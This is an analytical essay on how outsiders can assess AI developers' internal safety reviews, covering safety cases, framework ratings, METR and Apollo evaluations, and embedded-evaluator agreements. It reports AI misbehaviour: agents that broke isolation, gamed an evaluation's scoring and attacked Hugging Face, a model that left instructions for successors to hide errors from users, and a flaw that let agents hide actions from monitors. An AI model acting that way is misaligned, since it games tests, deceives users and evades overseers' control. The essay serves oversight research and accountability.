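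They also offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight example is weaker because the reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure meets that definition, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. It was an accident, but a model might need to get only one bad change past its checkers to cause similar damage deliberately.

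The reviewers had to supply that definition because DeepMind's paper didn't contain one. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools and memory around it. They didn't know whether the company had used the document to decide anything or had written it purely as research. They still praised it as unusually explicit by industry standards, which is fair, though those standards are low. A safety case therefore belongs in the decision file but can't replace it. It should have a version number, a date and the signatures of the people who relied on it.

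The record can also include objections to the safety argument. Safety engineers call a doubt that would undermine a claim, if correct, a "defeater". *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater's rationale, its underlying assumptions and how much it could damage the argument. The rationale matters most when the developer dismisses an objection, because an auditor will want to know why. The paper also warns that an author could inflate confidence in a case by filling it with weak objections and answering them all.

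*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example list of objections for a company it calls RobotCorp. One open objection, rated moderate, is that nobody has derived the 1-in-10,000 target in the main claim. Another, rated high, is that working with AI agents may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, and it is recorded as something no further evidence or argument can resolve. If a real developer approved a model with that objection still open, an auditor could tell that the decision-makers had knowingly accepted the risk, without needing to learn who had raised it.

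A safety case is an argument for going ahead, usually written by people who want to go ahead, so it may leave out what persuaded the review panel. For example, if two members gave way because a competitor was about to launch, anyone writing the safety case is unlikely to include that.

### What note-taking does to a discussion

Fuller minutes would reveal more of this if people kept talking the same way once they knew someone was taking notes. The committee that sets American interest rates offers unusually good evidence of whether they would. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members didn't realise that transcripts survived. In 1993 the committee agreed to publish the transcripts after a delay, so researchers can compare what members said before and after they knew others would read them.

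Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the FOMC, voiced less disagreement after the 1993 decision to publish transcripts of its meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analysed the transcripts with software and found that less experienced members conformed more but also seemed to prepare better. The better preparation appeared to outweigh the conformity on their measure of influence.

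Safety reviewers may have more to lose than central bankers, because they work for the company whose launch they are opposing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Although the dispute isn't about minutes and outsiders can't settle it from the two statements, it could still make a reviewer hesitate to sign a written dissent.

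A developer can reduce this drawback by recording panel members' positions but not their discussion. Each member of the example panel already writes a verdict before the meeting. Each could add their strongest objection, and anyone who changed their vote could write a sentence explaining why. The developer can also limit who reads the record. American air accident investigators may listen to a whole cockpit recording, but the law forbids them to release it, and they publish only the relevant parts of a transcript.

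If an auditor requires reviewers to record more than they are willing to write down, they will settle disagreements by phone before the meeting, and the file she receives will omit them. She can at least look for signs of this. If a panel has made difficult decisions for a year without recording one objection, its members are probably arguing off the record.

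## How much can outsiders learn from what developers publish?

Few outsiders will ever see a decision file, so customers, journalists and most researchers have to work from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and companies' answers to surveys. A framework contains promises, so a reader can judge how firm they are and notice when the company rewrites them. System cards and risk reports contain claims about particular models, and outsiders can test some of those claims once the model is on sale. Survey answers can cover matters a company has little other reason to write about, such as whether an outside evaluator has financial ties to it. The developer writes all of this material, and usually nobody outside the company has checked it.

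### Scoring what the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, first published it in December 2025 and have since revised it. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total.

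A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one, with further steps at 75%, 90% and 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked everything. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see the basis for each one.

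The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get by matching the best promises any company had made on each criterion. For governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%, the widest gap in the study. Banking and aviation have long used board committees, risk officers and auditors, so the researchers suggest that the problem may be that AI developers haven't adopted them. The ceiling for risk analysis was only 39%, so good methods may not exist yet.

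The ceiling helps rebut the claim that stronger promises are impossible, but nobody has shown that one company could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. G42, for example, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. The researchers concede that companies under less pressure to act on ambitious promises may find them easier to publish. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

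The individual governance scores are more informative than the averages. OpenAI scored 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and for a board committee with explicit oversight of safety, but 0% for internal audit. Six other companies, including Meta and Amazon, also scored 0% on internal audit, while Anthropic and G42 each got 25%. Companies did better on outside audit, with G42, Anthropic and OpenAI scoring highest. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (the developer of the Grok models) got only 10% each, for saying they might involve outside experts.

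All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. Anthropic has since agreed that it cannot veto METR's findings about risk, which is close to the promise the researchers were looking for. But the study gives credit only for what is in a company's framework, so the agreement would not raise Anthropic's score unless Anthropic also added it there.

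### When the wording changes

Readers can compare two versions of a developer's safety framework without trusting the developer, because both texts are public. Google DeepMind and xAI each revised their frameworks during a study by SaferAI, which found that both had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, xAI dropped that commitment and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify". It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, before publishing the final version, xAI had released Grok 4, whose scores on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds.

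In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, replacing the names of three councils in the February version with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". One threshold for AI research was a substantial acceleration, and the revision changed its baseline from the pace of 2020 to 2024, with "e.g. 2x" as the example, to "historical rates". The revision also changed the statement that safety cases "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

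None of this proves that either company became less careful. A developer may tighten its internal rules while shortening the public document, or drop a threshold because it was a bad one. Anthropic gave extensive reasons when it withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause, so critics could at least dispute those reasons. But vaguer wording makes later checks harder. Outsiders could once ask Google DeepMind whether its AGI Safety Council had approved a model, but they can hardly check for approval by "an appropriate function".

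### Grading the companies as well as their promises

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers more than frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. The evidence ends on 3 June, so the grades do not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July.

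Two of the six areas directly concern internal review. "Governance and accountability" covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. "Risk assessment" covers the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, whether independent experts reviewed those tests, and whether outsiders could test the model before release. The experts could decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a reader who sees a C can't tell whether the experts agreed on it or split between A and F.

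The two ratings put the leading developers in different orders:

| Developer | SaferAI, governance promises | Future of Life Institute, governance | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D- |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C+ |

The biggest disagreement is about xAI, which SaferAI placed above Google DeepMind on governance. xAI's framework promised to protect whistleblowers and to keep disclosing its risk assessments, and earned 75% for each promise. SaferAI's researchers note in the same study that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) despite its commitment to share test results. Their method scores promises, so breaking one doesn't lower the score. The institute's experts could consider what companies had done, and the index reports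 no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also graded the companies at least several months later, which may explain some of the differences.

Agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because the institute based its grades for safety frameworks on SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own experts did the grading, but if SaferAI overlooked a passage, both ratings could be wrong.

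Some of the index also depends on what the institute wants companies to do. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could decline to endorse that call and still run careful reviews.

The index's specific advice is more useful than its grades for judging a review procedure. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of internal use before, not after, a model is widely used inside the company. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A developer could clear this up in one sentence without revealing anything about a model.

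Stanford researchers also publish a Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how open companies are about their models. Openness doesn't guarantee good risk management, since a company could run a poor review and describe it honestly. Stanford HAI's separate *AI Index Report 2026* says that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

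### Reading one sentence in a system card

Suppose the system card for a new OpenAI model contains the sentence "The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and judged the safeguards sufficient for release." The group is real, and OpenAI has published enough about it for a reader to partly assess this claim.

| What the reader wants to know | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the group's job? | The Preparedness Framework | Can verify |
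| Does the card explain the decision to release, as the framework promises for major launches? | The card and the framework, side by side | Can verify |
| Do the safeguards work? | Outside testers' attacks on the released model | Can verify in part |
| Did the group receive reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards? | The framework, which provides for both | Can infer |
| Did the company's leadership go against the group? | The release, which followed a favourable judgement | Can infer that it didn't |
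| Did the group see every result, including those from abandoned tests? | Nothing public | Must trust |
| Did any member object, or ask for conditions? | Nothing public | Must trust |
| How long did the members spend on it? | Nothing public | Must trust |

OpenAI's framework allows its leadership to make decisions without the group's participation, so the sentence in the card, if accurate, shows that this didn't happen for this release. But the sentence would also be accurate if the members had split four to three, if they had spent twenty minutes on a summary that the product team wrote, or if they had asked for a stronger filter in May and given up in June.

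A reader can learn a little more from other documents. If five system cards in a row mention the group and the sixth doesn't, somebody should ask why, though the sixth may only have had a different editor. Documents written for other audiences can also help, as Anthropic's stock market filing did for anyone who had read only its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What a false statement would cost

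The best reason to believe the hypothetical sentence is that a lie would be risky. Members of the group would know it was false, and any of them might later leave and say so. Customers and investors who had relied on it might sue. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Bad publicity may matter more than the fine. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, and SaferAI cites research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

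These risks make it unlikely that a developer would invent a review that never took place. They do much less to stop it from describing a poor review in flattering words, because they apply only to statements that somebody could prove false. Legal liability may even encourage vagueness, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" approval.

Outsiders therefore learn more from a statement that few careless developers would publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers review their models carefully. If 90% of the careful ones and 75% of the careless ones would publish the sentence about the Safety Advisory Group, reading it raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to only 55%. Now suppose a developer writes that a named outsider read the whole file and was free to publish any disagreement. If only 40% of careful developers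 but just 5% of careless ones would publish that, the chance rises from 50% to 89%.

Critics say the ratings reward good documents, and this is largely true of SaferAI's scores, which a company could raise by improving its writing. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a developer could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything and still score well for having them. The Future of Life Institute's experts consider a wider range of evidence, but they also depend on what companies report, and the institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful.

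A low score is still informative. SaferAI's researchers argue that a weak framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management, and that companies should document the practices the researchers looked for. An outsider can reasonably decline to rely on a developer that hasn't said who can stop a release, though she can't conclude that nobody there has that authority.

Developers have a fair case against some of the scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's study with 8%, says in its framework that it leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously because research on that risk is too immature. That may be a mistake, but giving a reason is better than giving none, because readers can dispute it.

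A low-scoring developer can also reply that it does more than it writes down, and SaferAI's researchers accept that they can't rule this out. But that claim is easy to make, so a developer that wants to be believed could have an auditor confirm its unwritten practices and publish the level of assurance. It could also answer questions. The institute's survey invited companies to describe what their public documents leave out, including how they handle internal use of their models and what ties they have to their outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, which makes it harder for those four to complain that the graders overlooked their unpublished work.

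## What have outside reviewers been allowed to see inside, and what did they find?

People who rate a company's published documents never see inside it, so they can't tell whether it has described itself accurately. A few outsiders have been allowed inside, most of them from METR, a non-profit research organisation that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. They worked under terms negotiated with the companies they examined.

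Until recently, outside review mostly meant testing a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has allowed such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged several, including tests of deception, cyberattacks and laboratory planning. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least fifteen assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did twelve in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, without company involvement.

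METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026) is a fairly typical example. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and to the model's unedited written reasoning. It also updated its answers to some of METR's earlier questions about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew OpenAI could have removed something but couldn't tell whether it had.

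Testers may not get to check the safeguards that customers will rely on. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on one of OpenAI's models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer of a risk report examines the company's argument as well as its model. METR first did this for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to METR, Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit, trials with models deliberately trained to misbehave, and observations of released models. Much of this evidence was already in the public version of the report. METR also had its own estimates of the length of tasks Claude models could complete, which it had made for other purposes.

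METR conceded that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. This is a serious limit, but the review still has some use, because a reviewer who assumes the developer is honest can notice when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

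If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job and all 20 say no, the formula for a clean sample shows that up to 14% of the whole staff might still say yes. A yes-or-no question would also miss employees the model can't replace but who now get twice as much done with its help.

METR added that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%. People can overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them, so a survey could overstate the danger as easily as understate it.

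METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This objection looks stronger in hindsight, because when Anthropic announced six months later that it had met its threshold for automated research, it did not claim that its current models could replace its researchers.

METR kept the same verdict in an updated version of the review. Its finding that the argument was weak didn't show that the February models were dangerous, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. But the review showed that METR was willing to publish an unfavourable finding about a company whose cooperation it needed, and that Anthropic would let it. Outsiders can learn more about whether METR's approvals mean anything from that one review than from several favourable ones.

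### Reviewing the company as well as the model

Reviewers of a risk report have to wait for the company to write one. METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

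METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval to disclose certain non-public information, and then wrote the public report. It based its risk assessment on six key facts drawn from its own tests, information from the companies, an earlier exercise inside a developer, system cards and other published work.

METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff would still be reviewed, even though that model never triggers a pre-release test. METR also doesn't have to reach a verdict in the week before a launch, while the company waits for it.

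The companies chose which private facts readers could see, which is a weakness. A company could approve the reassuring facts for publication and refuse the rest, leaving METR to choose between a vague warning and silence. METR's overall judgement could take into account the unpublished facts the companies had shared with it, but readers have to trust that it did.

### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

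In August 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate what its agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The researchers came from METR and from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. They reportedly had six days on site.

METR reported that the evaluation had been running about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation scored answers, not to steal the answers.

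At 30 seconds per item and eight hours a day, one person would have needed 73 days to read all of this, which was longer than the investigators had. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they doubted. Software can count messages reliably, and a person can check the count by reading a few hundred messages picked at random. Working out why the agents under investigation acted as they did takes more judgement, so outsiders should give METR's account of the motive less weight than its numbers.

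The investigation was still much better than an internal inquiry alone, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the story came out, and outsiders could compare its account with one from researchers who had seen the records. However, OpenAI decided how long the researchers could stay. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company now presents the investigation as part of its years of work with outside evaluators.

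### Short stays inside two companies

METR had already sent people inside AI developers to look for flaws in the systems that monitor AI agents and flag suspicious actions. In March 2026, METR published the results of an exercise at Anthropic in which one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

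METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that they worked on company devices that never left the building. They too found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system.

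This is the nearest thing to a published report from an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the developer for a period with access to internal systems or staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers had no right to reveal what it had removed. They said they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

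In both exercises, one or two outsiders found flaws within three weeks that the companies' own staff had missed. This is a good reason to let outsiders in, but it is also worrying because many more flaws may remain. Such flaws would also matter for any later attempt to show that models have behaved well inside a company, because the evidence would come largely from these monitoring systems.

### Why a finished model is too late

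In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies on a longer-term basis as the first step in his plan for "pacing" the development of frontier AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too. Ten days later, OpenAI said outsiders could assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

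Apollo Research argued for this on three grounds. First, the worst losses of control may come from models that only the company's staff use, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks also depend on what people do around the model, such as whether they monitor every use of it and how the company responds when something looks wrong. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

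OpenAI's own findings illustrate the first problem. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tested only the finished model might have noticed that it hid errors, but would have struggled to trace the cause.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turned the argument into four claims that a developer ought to be able to make. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. For each claim, a reviewer needs different material:

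- **Training did not encourage subversion.** The reviewer has to see the training data, what the company rewarded, and checkpoints from different stages.
- **Demanding tests do not bring it out.** The reviewer needs the models themselves and enough computing power to test them properly.
- **Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.** This depends on records of internal use, and on monitoring that would have caught an attempt.
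- **Monitors would notice if a model reasoned about it.** The reviewer has to read the model's unedited reasoning and find out whether it matches what the model does.

A reviewer can disprove any of the first three claims with a single clear counterexample, but needs much wider access to support one. For example, a reviewer who sees a tenth of the training records might find a reward that encouraged deception, but if she finds nothing, she has learned very little about the rest of the records.

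### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It also counted these towards its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic. The METR entries draw on CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Apollo entries draw on Apollo Research, Mowshowitz, UA.News and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

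| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six, with Anthropic laptops and office space | Six, on OpenAI's equipment |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to agreed claims, for particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
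| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can suggest others. Someone must record formal conversations |
| Duration | No end date in press reports | Four months |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Two public reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
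| Right to describe limits | METR can explain and dispute redactions without revealing what they cover | Apollo can describe its conditions, the questions it couldn't assess and the effect of redactions |

METR's terms are better on almost every row, but Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on those terms. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. How much an outside review of Anthropic's work can tell readers therefore depends partly on the evaluator's level of access.

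OpenAI's other three assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. A second METR project is meant to test the monitoring again. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire studies what happens inside the model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work.

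Apollo's rule on interviews is the most unusual of these terms. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week in October, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It needs a company attestation from OpenAI or independent proof, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

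This rule has some merit because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an attestation commits the company to an answer that people can later hold against it. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over which staff statements become evidence. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something about monitoring can't tell whether the engineer was wrong or the company found the statement embarrassing. Apollo could reduce this problem by publishing how many attestations it asked for, how many it received, and the subject of each one that OpenAI declined.

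### The dispute over Apollo's pilot

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

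Chen also said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Reinforcement learning is one part of a model's training, so the two men may largely agree about what Apollo can see now. If so, they disagree about whether that run is the whole assessment or its starting point. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae, and OpenAI hasn't specified which part of Meinke's statement it considers wrong.

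OpenAI announced that Apollo would work in two stages, so a narrow beginning isn't necessarily a broken promise. But in the same announcement, OpenAI promised that the first stage would include access to selected public and unreleased models and to records of interventions in training. Apollo's own announcement describes work "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment". If Apollo can examine only one reinforcement learning run, it will have some evidence about whether that run encouraged subversion, but very little about whether models attempted it while employees were using them.

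Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the four claims and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), though it also called the pilot an ambitious first step. Transluce said that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

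Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo insisted on the right to describe the limits of its review in public. The reviewers who examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer could not even disclose redactions on their own. Apollo could settle much of the dispute by publishing a dated list of what it asked for and how OpenAI replied.

### Objections to the terms, and the companies' reasons

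Before the December dispute, Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff talk to one another all day.

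Slack messages are probably the most useful record OpenAI is withholding. People ask questions there and complain about rushed tests without thinking about how an auditor will read it. A reviewer could search for the name of an abandoned test and find the conversation where someone decided to drop it. But the messages also contain personal matters, legal advice and product plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could compromise, for example by letting reviewers search the channels of the teams that test and approve models.

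The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. This works if an assessor already knows whom to ask for, but it works badly for an employee who has noticed a problem nobody else is looking for, because she has to accept that her employer will know she came forward.

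The companies have serious reasons for caution. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They also worried that reviewers might take what they learned to a rival. This could happen without any disloyalty, because METR now works inside both companies, and a researcher who has seen one solve a problem may find it hard to forget the solution when she visits the other. Evaluators could send different people to each company, as audit firms do for competing clients, but two teams of six are a lot for a small organisation.

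Commercial secrets are also difficult to separate from safety evidence. According to CNA, information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can be what a reviewer needs to assess a model's risks. Details of how a company rewards a model during training may be very valuable to a competitor, and they are also the best evidence about whether training encouraged deception. Redacting these details removes the evidence from the public report, but the reviewer can still use it to reach a conclusion. Letting reviewers see such material is therefore more important than letting them publish it.

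Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a company can protect its secrets with fewer restrictions than OpenAI has imposed. It excludes three kinds of material and gives METR access to most of the rest. However, Anthropic granted this access only recently, and if anything leaks, other companies will treat the leak as proof that OpenAI was right to be careful.

OpenAI's spokesperson also told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. There were no standards in November, but there were proposals OpenAI could have adopted. METR had suggested private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed building each evaluation around safety claims that the reviewer tries to verify or disprove, which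 is roughly the form OpenAI accepted for Apollo's pilot. Apollo warned that such evaluations might achieve little if reviewers lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. A company can reasonably start small while standards are unsettled, but it should then avoid describing the arrangement as employee-like.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

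Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt in some ways. A resident examiner can watch a decision develop over several months, while a visitor sees only the file prepared for the visit. Examiners also spend much of their time on a bank's internal controls, and an outsider would want someone to do the same kind of work at an AI developer.

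Bank examiners have much more power than METR, however. The law gives them access to a bank, and the bank can't make them leave if it dislikes their findings. They can require documents, and their agencies can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if it publishes a finding that the company's safeguards are inadequate, Anthropic doesn't have to act on it.

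Legal privilege is a smaller difference. Anthropic keeps privileged documents from METR because sharing them could endanger the privilege. American banks once had a similar worry about their supervisors, so Congress let them give privileged documents to their regulators without waiving the privilege against anyone else. A company can't create that protection for METR by contract.

Unlike the bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it has found. American bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank isn't allowed to publish them, so depositors learn of a problem only if the regulator takes public action or the bank collapses. Although METR is a weaker inspector, it may be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's reviews than a strong inspector that has to keep its findings secret.

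Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic because six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, who rotate and have decades of examined process behind them. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that METR's team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the reading. The exercises in March and the summer suggest that even one or two people can find important flaws. Krell would presumably answer, as he did about security audits in general, that two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. Their report is then good evidence about those areas but almost none about the rest. His suggested test is whether Anthropic lets the number of evaluators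 grow as its models become more capable.

More examiners wouldn't be enough either. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time, even though they had legal powers that METR lacks. If METR finds a serious flaw at Anthropic, outsiders should ask what the company did about it and whether METR went back to check.

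### Who examines the review procedure itself?

Most outside reviewers have examined models, safeguards or arguments. METR tested a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI covered monitoring, one of the safeguards a review panel relies on, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered an incident. METR's reviews of risk reports come closer to examining how the company makes decisions, because Anthropic's decision-makers read those reports, but a reviewer can find a flaw in a report without learning whether the chief executive noticed it before approving the report.

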